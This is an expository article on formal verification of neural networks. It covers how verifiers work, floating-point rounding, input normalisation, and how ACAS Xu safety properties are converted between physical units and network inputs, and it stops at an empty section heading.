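# Input normalisation and floating-point rounding in neural-network verification

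## What a neural-network verifier proves, and how computers store numbers

Neural-network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as its designers require on every input in a given set. Unlike testing, which only samples the set, a proof covers even the inputs nobody thought to try, so verification attracts engineers who want to use networks in aircraft, robots and other safety-critical systems. The program that searches for the proof is called a verifier.

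A verifier proves a theorem about a mathematical function from real numbers to real numbers. The people who want the theorem usually care about a physical system, such as two aircraft some number of feet apart and an onboard computer that rounds nearly every result it calculates. Going from the function to the system involves a change of units and a lot of rounding, and either can make a statement that is true of the function false of the system.

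### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. Verification research deals mostly with one such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which returns $\max(0, z)$: it leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. In the notation of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, layer $i$ computes

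$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $W_i$ is the matrix of weights, $B_i$ the vector of biases and $V_{i-1}$ the output of the layer before. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative.

The networks that Katz and colleagues set out to verify came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Together, the 45 networks replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Each has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has five outputs, one score per possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas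 most classifiers choose the highest. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Property 1 of the benchmark covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, and it requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a fixed threshold.

Property 1 has the same shape as most properties in the field. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ on the output. The network $f$ satisfies the property if

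$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

To check the property, a verifier searches for a violation, meaning an $x$ for which $P(x)$ is true and $Q(f(x))$ is false. The file that describes this search is called the query. If such an $x$ exists, the query is satisfiable ("sat") and $x$ is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a given image to receive the same label as that image. The margin over a competing class is the predicted class's score minus the competing class's score. The network is robust at the given image if every margin stays positive for all images within distance $\epsilon$.

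A network with two inputs and one neuron is small enough to verify by hand. Let

$$y = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x_1 \le 1,\quad 0 \le x_2 \le 1,$$

and write $z$ for the sum inside the maximum. The largest value of $z$ is 2.5, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The smallest is −0.5, at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. So $y$ runs from 0 to 2.5. The property $y \le 3$ therefore holds, and a query for $y > 3$ is unsat. The property $y \le 2$ fails, with (1, 0) as a counterexample. The property $y \le 2.5$ holds too, but with nothing to spare: a verifier whose arithmetic erred upward by any amount at all would fail to prove it.

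In VNN-LIB, the standard query language of the field, the search for a violation of $y \le 2$ looks like this (after a line that gives the language version):

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.0))
```

The weights are in a separate file, normally in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) introduced the word `real` so that whoever writes the query explicitly permits treating the network as a function on the real numbers, even though it will run in floating point. If the query uses `float32` instead, it concerns the network in 32-bit arithmetic. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this difference.

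### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Most verifiers can also answer "unknown", so a verifier that always gives this answer is sound but useless. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a program that searches for counterexamples by trial and error, and reports the property as proved whenever it finds none, is complete but not sound.

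Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, and a complete one to reach a proof or a counterexample in finite time. That time can be very long, and a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, settling some queries and leaving the rest open.

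A verifier's soundness is always relative to a particular function. For nearly every published verifier, that function is the network computed in real-number arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that soundness for this function does not imply soundness for the deployed network.

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). When two tools contradict each other, the one that answered "sat" has the burden of proof, since a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output.

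Even that check depends on arithmetic. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the query's constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly and recomputed every output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks. A counterexample whose output met the violation condition only to within $10^{-4}$ still earned full points but could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run is also a rounded computation, and a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass on one machine and fail on another.

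### Three families of verifier

ReLU makes the problem hard. If every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network becomes linear, and linear programming can handle it quickly. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations, and Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The families of verifiers differ in how they try to avoid checking every combination.

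Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Reluplex, an SMT solver built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method of linear programming. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. It lets these pairs violate the ReLU function temporarily and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only after repairing the same neuron five times. On property 1, it returned unsat for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

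Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers optimise over linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first compute a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each neuron's sum $z$. If $l \ge 0$ or $u \le 0$, the neuron is stable, and its ReLU reduces to $y = z$ or $y = 0$. Otherwise it is unstable, and one binary variable $a$ encodes it exactly:

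$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

In the worked example, $l = -0.5$ and $u = 2.5$. Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. A large share of the neurons are stable when the input region is small, which let Tjeng and colleagues verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

Bound propagation computes ranges instead of searching for a solution. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper bound through each layer, as in the hand calculation. It is fast but ignores dependencies between neurons. For example, a network with one input $x$ can add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which gives $|x|$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum, although the true maximum is 1.

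Linear bounds can recover what intervals lose. The method CROWN, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) sets it out, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and carries the lines back from the output to the input. In the $|x|$ network the two upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Their sum is exactly 1, because the $x$ cancels. The whole backward pass costs about as much as computing a gradient, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). On bigger networks some looseness remains, so bound propagation alone is incomplete. Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks: split the input region, or split an unstable neuron into its two cases, then bound each part separately and repeat where the bounds are still too loose.

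Current tools combine these methods. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and switches to MILP for some smaller networks. The runner-up, vibecheck, uses a similar mixture, and its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, embeds bounding techniques in an SMT-style search. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, now with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

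### Floating-point numbers

Verifiers and networks alike run on computers, and a computer can store only finitely many numbers. The IEEE 754 standard, which dates from 1985, defines the formats that most hardware uses. A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. It has a sign, an exponent and a significand (the significant digits):

$$(-1)^s \times 1.f \times 2^e.$$

Here $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ the exponent and $f$ the string of bits after the point. The leading 1 is always there, so the format does not store it. Three sizes matter for neural networks.

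| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff $u$ | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | 10 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9\times10^{-4}$ | $6.10\times10^{-5}$ | 65,504 |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0\times10^{-8}$ | $1.18\times10^{-38}$ | $3.40\times10^{38}$ |
| float64 | 11 | 52 | $2^{-53} \approx 1.1\times10^{-16}$ | $2.23\times10^{-308}$ | $1.80\times10^{308}$ |

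The spacing between neighbouring numbers is uneven. From $2^e$ to $2^{e+1}$, float32 numbers lie $2^{e-23}$ apart, so the gap doubles at every power of two. Just above 1 it is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. At 50,000, a plausible distance in feet between two aircraft, it is $2^{-8}$, or roughly a twentieth of an inch. In float16 the gap at 50,000 is 32 feet. (A network would not normally receive the number 50,000 as it stands, because normalisation shifts and rescales each input first.)

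When an exact result falls between two neighbours, a rounding rule picks one of them. The default, round to nearest with ties to even, picks the closer neighbour and, in an exact tie, the one whose last significand bit is 0. Directed rounding always goes the same way: toward $+\infty$, toward $-\infty$ or toward zero. A verifier can use the first two to round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. For addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, the standard demands correct rounding, meaning the exact mathematical result, rounded once. Under round-to-nearest and in the normal range, this gives the basic error law

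$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

where $\mathrm{fl}$ marks the computed result, $\circ$ is the operation and $u$ is the unit roundoff, half the gap between 1 and the next larger number. With directed rounding the error can be nearly twice as large.

Rounding errors appear before any arithmetic starts. A fraction in lowest terms has a finite binary expansion only if its denominator is a power of two, so one tenth does not have one. In base 2 it is 0.0001100110011…, with 0011 repeating. Float32 stores the nearest number it can represent, which is $13{,}421{,}773 \times 2^{-27}$, or 0.10000000149…. Float64 stores 0.1000000000000000055…, and float16 stores 0.09997558…, which is slightly below 0.1. The bound $x \le 0.1$ therefore defines a slightly different set in each format.

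Because computers round after each step, floating-point addition is not associative, and the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. In float32, neighbouring numbers just above $2^{24}$ are 2 apart, so the first sum, 16,777,217, lies halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The tie rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting $2^{24}$ leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. (Rounding toward $+\infty$ in the original order would give 2.) Float64 gives 1 in either order, but has the same problem at $2^{53}$. This affects neural networks because a neuron is essentially a long sum followed by a ReLU. Two programs with identical weights can add the terms in different orders, and the neuron may be active in one and inactive in the other.

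The standard also reserves some bit patterns for special cases. Subnormals fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number at a fixed spacing ($1.4\times10^{-45}$ in float32). The error law above fails for results in this range, where a product can lose most of its digits or round to zero. A result too large for the format becomes infinity, as 70,000 does in float16. Infinity minus infinity, or zero divided by zero, produces NaN ("not a number"). Every ordering comparison with NaN is false. If a network outputs NaN, the property $y \le 2$ therefore fails, but a search for $y > 2$ would miss the violation because that comparison is also false.

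### From the stated property to the running network

Cordeiro and colleagues name two gaps between what engineers want and what verifiers prove. The embedding gap is the lack of a checked link between a property stated in meaningful units and the version the verifier receives. The implementation gap is the difference between the idealised network and the program that runs. In more detail, a requirement such as property 1 of ACAS Xu takes five forms on its way to the aircraft, and something can change at each step.

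1. The stated property is in physical units such as feet and radians, and a mistaken or ambiguous unit changes which encounters it covers.
2. The normalised property restates it in the network's own input scale, and a wrong constant in the conversion yields a theorem about a different set of encounters.
3. The bounds as stored numbers are rounded versions of the normalised ones, so the set can lose inputs at its edge or gain some.
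4. The verifier's arithmetic can make a computed bound tighter than the true one, and the verifier may then report a false property as proved.
5. The deployed network's arithmetic gives outputs slightly different from those of the real-number function, so the running program can violate a property that the function satisfies.

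## Why networks are trained on normalised inputs

Before each call to an ACAS Xu network, the surrounding program normalises all five measurements by shifting and rescaling them into numbers of roughly the same size. The developers trained the network on numbers normalised in this way. Normalisation takes an input from the problem space, where quantities have units such as feet, to the input space, where they have none. Without it, training would be very slow or would fail, so verifiers often have to work with unitless numbers that a pilot could not interpret.

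### The formulas

Most input normalisation has the form

$$\tilde x_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j},$$

with a shift $m_j$ and a scale $s_j$ for each input $j$. The methods differ in how they choose the two constants.

| Method | Shift $m_j$ | Scale $s_j$ | Normalised training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | mean | standard deviation | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Min-max scaling | minimum | maximum minus minimum | from 0 to 1 |
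| ACAS Xu | mean | maximum minus minimum | mean 0, total spread about 1 |

*The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods, including standardisation and min-max scaling. The ACAS Xu form mixes these two. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties of neural networks, includes code for it.

Other choices are common enough that a network's field is not a reliable guide to its normalisation. One of the models in *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) divides some quantities by their standard deviation but does not shift them, because shifting would make the model's terms harder to interpret. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), which fits models of elastic materials, scales each quantity so that its largest observed magnitude is 1.

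The constants $m_j$ and $s_j$ come from the training data and then stay fixed. Pinheiro and colleagues compute them after setting the test data aside, so that information about the test set doesn't leak into training. After training, changing $m_j$ or $s_j$ changes the function from inputs in feet to advisories, just as changing a weight would.

Developers often normalise the values that the network learns to predict as well. The program then has to undo the scaling on the way out:

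$$y = s_y\,\tilde y + m_y.$$

The nuclear-mass networks, for example, output normalised numbers that this formula converts back into millions of electronvolts. ACAS Xu also scales its outputs, using the same shift and the same positive scale factor for all five scores. The advisories therefore rank the same in either unit, and a property that only compares scores with each other needs no output conversion. Property 1 compares a score with a fixed threshold, which does need to be converted.

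### How unequal scales slow training

Training usually means some version of gradient descent. The training program computes the derivative of the loss (the measure of error) with respect to each weight, then moves every weight a small step against its derivative. In the basic version a single number, the learning rate $\eta$, sets the step size for all weights. For a neuron with sum $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$, the chain rule gives

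$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

A weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If the distance is 50,000 and the angle is 1, each gradient step changes the distance weight 50,000 times as much as the angle weight. The distance weight should change much less than the angle weight, because the same change to it has 50,000 times the effect on $z$.

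Course notes from Willamette University use the example of a linear model whose input is the weight of a car, around 3,000 pounds. The best coefficient is about −0.01. If the current value is off by 0.001, the prediction is off by 3 and the gradient is 3 × 3,000 = 9,000. To avoid overshooting, the learning rate has to stay below about $10^{-7}$. But a bias that is off by 0.1 has a gradient of only 0.1, so correcting it at that learning rate takes about 10 million steps.

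For a single linear neuron fitted by least squares, the slowdown can be calculated exactly. The loss over $N$ examples is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top x_n + b - y_n\right)^2.$$

The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. When the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the Hessian is diagonal, and the entry for each weight is the variance of its input. The condition number $\kappa$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. A loss with a large $\kappa$ is called ill-conditioned. Its surface is shaped like a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor.

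Suppose the neuron has two inputs, a distance spread evenly over 60,760 feet and an angle spread evenly over $2\pi$ radians, both already centred on zero. An even spread of width $R$ has variance $R^2/12$, so for the two weights

$$\kappa = \left(\frac{60{,}760}{2\pi}\right)^2 \approx 9.35\times10^7.$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The process diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, so the distance weight caps the learning rate and the angle weight barely moves. Ye (2024), in *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization*, gives the convergence factor for the best possible $\eta$ as

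$$r = \frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}.$$

In this example, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 108 million steps. If both inputs are first divided by their ranges, $\kappa$ is 1 and a single step reaches the minimum.

The bias acts as a weight on a constant input of 1, so it adds a direction with its own curvature and, if the other inputs are not centred, a correlation with them. The next table includes the bias and starts from distances between 0 and 60,760 feet and angles between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, evenly spread and independent.

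| Inputs to the neuron | Condition number | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $4.9\times10^9$ | 5.7 billion |
| Centred, not rescaled | $3.1\times10^8$ | 350 million |
| Min-max scaled | 28 | 33 |
| Centred, divided by range (ACAS Xu form) | 12 | 14 |
| Standardised | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling accounts for most of the benefit here, and the choice between methods matters little. Centring becomes more important when there are many inputs. *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) considers $N$ independent inputs with the same mean $m$ and variance $v$. Given enough training examples, one eigenvalue of the Hessian is $Nm^2+v$ and all the others are $v$. For 1,000 pixels scaled to between 0 and 1, with mean 0.5 and variance 1/12, the largest eigenvalue is about 3,000 times the others, even though every pixel has the same scale. Subtracting the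 mean makes all the eigenvalues equal.

The classical reference for practitioners is *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a book chapter that grew out of a 1996 workshop talk. It collects practical tricks for training networks and explains why they work. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) still cites it for the ideal case, in which transforming the inputs turns the Hessian into the identity matrix. This transformation centres the inputs, then whitens them by multiplying them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. Whitening also removes correlations between inputs, which none of the formulas in the first table can do because they treat each input separately.

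### From one neuron to a network

Ye extends the argument to a neuron in the first layer of a real network. Let $X_e$ be the matrix of training inputs, one column per example, with a row of ones on top for the bias. The Hessian for that neuron's weights is $X_e S X_e^\top$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix containing the loss's second derivative at each example. It follows that

$$\kappa(\text{Hessian}) \le \kappa(X_e)^2\,\kappa(S),$$

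so a thousandfold mismatch in the data can cost a factor of a million in conditioning. Ye's analysis shows that centring never makes $\kappa(X_e)$ worse. Standardisation also gives every row of $X_e$ the same length, and by an older theorem this comes close to the best that any separate rescaling of the rows could do. For five inputs and a bias, it is within a factor of $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4.

The theory describes gradient descent on the whole training set, close to a minimum. Practical training uses small random batches, and *Machine Learning* points out that a deep network's Hessian changes with the weights, so no fixed transformation of the inputs can keep it well-conditioned. Popular optimisers such as Adam also partly compensate for poor conditioning. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradients, which Ye interprets as an approximate rescaling of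 the Hessian. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that normalisation may still help with Adam.

Experiments suggest that normalising inputs can improve accuracy a lot. Pinheiro and colleagues trained standard models on 16 datasets with the default settings of common software libraries (scikit-learn's default optimiser for neural networks is Adam). On a dataset of 13,611 dry beans of seven varieties, a small feed-forward network classified 29.8% of the test beans correctly with raw inputs and 93.3% with standardised ones. The raw run finished in 0.34 seconds and the standardised run in 2.4, which suggests that training on raw inputs stalled and stopped early. A random forest, which splits on one input at a time and so hardly depends on scale, scored about 92% either way. Scaling did not help the network on every dataset. The network was perfect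 on the small iris dataset with or without scaling, and it did slightly better without scaling on a dataset of glass samples. Pinheiro and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for the raw data, so the bean result probably overstates how much accuracy a careful engineer would lose by using raw inputs.

Defaults matter because other parts of the training recipe, such as the choice of initial weights, are designed for normalised inputs. The Willamette notes recommend drawing each weight at random between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the neuron. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, this keeps the variance of the neuron's sum below 1. With five inputs the limit is about 0.45. A raw distance of 50,000 feet with a typical starting weight of 0.2 contributes 10,000 to the sum, while an angle contributes at most 1.4 and a speed of 1,200 at most about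 540. The sign of the distance weight then determines, for nearly every encounter, whether the neuron is active. A ReLU neuron that is always active is a linear function, and one that is always inactive has zero gradient, so its weights do not change.

The choice of learning rate also depends on the scale of the inputs. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) derives rules for reusing a learning rate on networks of different sizes, assuming that each input has mean 0 and variance 1. Under these rules, the input layer needs a different learning rate if the data have a different scale.

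### Where the conversion takes place

In their paper on the Vehicle language, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) model a complete program as $u(f(e(x)))$, where ordinary code calls a neural component. The embedding $e$ normalises the input, $f$ is the network, and the unembedding $u$ converts the output back into meaningful terms. Developers can put $e$ in three places, and their choice determines which function a verifier receives.

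ACAS Xu keeps $e$ in separate preprocessing code. The network file contains only $f$, so the verifier proves statements about $f$ and the query has to use normalised numbers. Daggitt and colleagues give an example in which a network steers a car and $e$ maps positions between −4 and 4 metres onto the interval from 0 to 1. The property covers sensor readings up to 3.25 metres from the centre of the road. In the query this becomes $0.09375 \le x_0 \le 0.90625$, and the file does not show that these numbers were converted from metres.

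The conversion can instead be an extra layer at the front of the network file. Normalisation only subtracts and divides by constants, so a linear layer can do it. If $m$ and $s$ are the vectors of shifts and scales, and $D = \mathrm{diag}(1/s)$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $1/s_j$, that layer has weights $D$ and bias $-Dm$. *Non-Intrusive Hyperreduction by a Physics-Augmented Neural Network with Second-Order Sobolev Training* (2026) standardises its inputs with such a layer, frozen so that training leaves it unchanged. The verifier then receives $f(e(x))$, and the query can state input bounds in feet and radians. The constants also stay with the weights when someone copies the file. If the outputs are still normalised, the output half of the query needs converting as before.

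Folding removes the extra layer by merging it into the first layer of $f$. With first-layer weights $W$ and bias $b$,

$$W\tilde x + b = WD(x-m) + b = (WD)\,x + (b - WDm).$$

The folded network therefore uses

$$W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}(1/s), \qquad b' = b - W\,\mathrm{diag}(1/s)\,m,$$

and takes $x$ in physical units. The step works because no activation function comes between the normalisation and the first weighted sum. Ye uses the same algebra to absorb the trainable scale and shift of batch normalisation, which normalises values between layers, into the layer that follows.

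The previous section's worked example used the neuron $\max(0,\,2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)$. If $x_1$ is a distance between 10,000 and 60,000 feet and $x_2$ a speed between 100 and 1,100 feet per second, both min-max scaled, then $m = (10{,}000,\ 100)$ and $s = (50{,}000,\ 1{,}000)$. Folding the normalisation into the neuron gives new weights of $2/50{,}000 = 0.00004$ and $-1/1{,}000 = -0.001$, and a new bias of $0.5 - 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2$. At 60,000 feet and 100 feet per second, the folded neuron gives $2.4 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.5$, the same maximum as before.

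If the last layer has no ReLU, we can fold output scaling into it in the same way, by multiplying its weights and bias by $s_y$ and then adding $m_y$ to the bias. However, many convolutional networks for images pad the edges with zeros after normalisation. A normalised zero corresponds to a raw value of $m$, so a folded network that still pads with zeros computes something different near the edges.

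Folding should come after training, because the folded network takes raw inputs and training it further would bring back their poor conditioning. In the example, the two weights now differ by a factor of 25 instead of 2.

| Place of the conversion | Function the verifier receives | Input bounds in the query |
|---|---|---|
| Separate preprocessing code | $f$, without the conversion | normalised |
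| First layer of the network file | $f(e(x))$, with the conversion as a visible layer | physical units |
| Folded into the first weights | $f(e(x))$, as a network of the original shape | physical units |

All three arrangements compute the same function from measurements to advisories in real-number arithmetic, but rounding makes their results differ slightly on a computer. A folded ACAS Xu network would have the same five inputs and layers as the original, so the file's structure would not show which units the inputs should be in.

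## Converting a safety property from physical units to network inputs

A proof about the ACAS Xu network $f$ alone concerns normalised vectors. Applying it to aircraft requires a second argument that links the numbers in the query to feet, radians and feet per second. This argument is short and does not depend on what the network has learned.

### When a proof carries over

Let $P$ be the set of physical inputs that the requirement covers, and let $Q(x, r)$ be the condition it places on an input $x$ and a result $r$. As before, $e$ normalises the input and $u$ converts the output back. The stated property is

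$$\forall x \in P:\; Q\big(x,\; u(f(e(x)))\big).$$

The verifier works with a set $Z$ of normalised vectors and a condition $R(z, y)$ on a normalised input and a raw network output. The verified property is

$$\forall z \in Z:\; R\big(z,\; f(z)\big).$$

The verified property implies the stated one under two conditions:

1. $e(P) \subseteq Z$, so every permitted physical input normalises to a vector in $Z$.
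2. For every $x$ in $P$ and every $y$, $R(e(x), y)$ implies $Q(x, u(y))$.

To prove this, take any $x$ in $P$. By condition 1, $e(x)$ is in $Z$, so the verified property gives $R(e(x), f(e(x)))$. Condition 2 with $y = f(e(x))$ then gives $Q(x, u(f(e(x))))$. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the stated property holds.

The proof doesn't depend on any property of $f$, so an engineer can check both conditions before training, and they still hold after retraining as long as $e$ and $u$ are unchanged.

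Daggitt and colleagues treat this step as the second part of a three-part proof. In their example, a car with a noisy position sensor must stay on the road in a crosswind. They first prove, in the proof assistant Agda, that any controller meeting a certain condition keeps the car on the road. The second part converts that condition from metres to the network's inputs, and in the third, a verifier checks that the network meets it. They argue that existing tools handle the second part badly, because verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code in $e$ and $u$, and in a proof assistant somebody would have to write out the normalised property by hand, possibly over tens of thousands of inputs.

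The car also shows why $R$ has to mention the input. Its controller condition says that the output $y$, plus twice the current sensor reading, minus the previous reading, must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The car's normalisation turns a reading of $p$ metres into $z = (p+4)/8$, so $p = 8z - 4$. Substituting for both readings turns the condition into

$$2.75 < 16z_0 - 8z_1 + y < 5.25.$$

The two conditions allow errors in one direction only. $Z$ may be larger than $e(P)$, and $R$ may be stricter than $Q$ requires. Either makes verification harder, but a proof is still valid. If $Z$ misses part of $e(P)$, the proof does not cover some permitted inputs.

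A query describes violations of the property, so it is easy to err in the wrong direction when converting it. A conversion is safe if every physical violation becomes a solution of the query. Extra solutions can cause false alarms, but missing ones can let a verifier "prove" a false property.

### When a counterexample carries back

A counterexample $z$ to the verified property corresponds to a physical violation if some $x$ in $P$ has $e(x) = z$ and the converse of condition 2 holds at $x$, meaning that $Q(x, u(y))$ implies $R(e(x), y)$. Then $Q$ must fail at $x$, because otherwise $R$ would hold at $z$. When $Z = e(P)$ and both implications hold throughout $P$, the stated and verified properties are equivalent, and every counterexample corresponds to a physical violation.

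With the usual normalisation, $x_j = s_j z_j + m_j$, so the engineer can compute $x$, check whether it is in $P$, and evaluate the original requirement there. This is worth doing even when the conversion looks exact.

The Vehicle tutorial, for example, checks property 3 of ACAS Xu, under which the network must not advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For one network, the tool reports a counterexample in physical units with a relative heading of 3.09999732 radians. Property 3 covers only headings of at least 3.10, so this encounter lies outside $P$ by about 0.0000027 radians and does not violate the property as written. The discrepancy probably comes from rounding or a numerical tolerance in the verifier. The network probably does violate property 3, since a separate MathWorks run also found a violation on the same network.

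### What conversion does to a box

Most queries describe the input set as a box, meaning an interval for each input. Scaling each coordinate separately preserves this shape. If $a_j \le x_j \le b_j$ and $s_j > 0$, then

$$\frac{a_j - m_j}{s_j} \;\le\; z_j \;\le\; \frac{b_j - m_j}{s_j}.$$

Every $z_j$ in this interval comes from exactly one $x_j$ in the original interval, and the coordinates vary independently, so normalisation maps the original box exactly onto the new one. A negative scale would swap the interval's endpoints.

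Linear constraints that link several inputs also stay linear after normalisation. For example, "the intruder is at least 100 feet per second slower than one's own aircraft" is $v_{\text{int}} \le v_{\text{own}} - 100$ in physical units. With the ACAS Xu constants, it becomes $1200\,z_4 \le 1100\,z_3 - 50$, where $z_3$ and $z_4$ are the normalised speeds of one's own aircraft and the intruder.

The logarithm is increasing, so it maps an interval of positive numbers to an interval, and a box of positive inputs stays a box. An interval that starts at zero has no finite lower end after the conversion. Taking logarithms can also make a linear constraint nonlinear. If both speeds were converted this way, the constraint $x_4 \le x_3 - 100$ would become $\exp(z_4) \le \exp(z_3) - 100$, which has a curved boundary.

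Some normalisations, such as whitening, can mix the inputs through a matrix, which usually turns the input box into a slanted solid. The engineer can describe this solid exactly with linear inequalities, or keep the original box and add the matrix to the network as a first layer. A simpler option is to enclose the solid in a new upright box. This is safe but loose, because the new box also contains inputs that the original property excludes. A square rotated by 45 degrees needs an upright box of twice its area, and with four inputs a rotation can increase the volume by a factor of 16.

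A box in $x$ and $y$ coordinates becomes a curved region in polar coordinates. This matters for ACAS Xu because its networks take a distance and an angle, while a simulator or navigation system may store positions as $x$ and $y$. Example code in MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* computes the distance from Cartesian positions with a square root, and a related MathWorks simulation converts positions and headings in a separate preprocessing block.

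Suppose the intruder is somewhere in a square, between 3,000 and 4,000 feet ahead and between 3,000 and 4,000 feet to the left. Its distance then ranges from about 4,243 to 5,657 feet, and its angle from 0.644 to 0.927 radians. Only some combinations of distance and angle occur in the square. At the shortest distance, for example, the only possible angle is 0.785 radians. A query with those two intervals covers a slice of a ring with nearly twice the area of the square. A counterexample in the extra area would be a genuine encounter that the requirement doesn't cover.

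Angles also wrap around, which can split one range of directions into two intervals. Property 6, for example, covers distant intruders in every direction except within 0.7 radians of straight ahead. The network's angle jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ directly behind the aircraft, so Katz and colleagues write the condition as two intervals. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the competition's format permits "or" in the input condition, so a single query can contain both intervals.

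One-hot encoding represents a choice among $k$ categories by $k$ inputs, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the set becomes isolated points. The smallest box around them also contains vectors such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which correspond to no physical situation. Running $k$ queries, each with one category fixed, avoids the problem.

### The ACAS Xu networks and their constants

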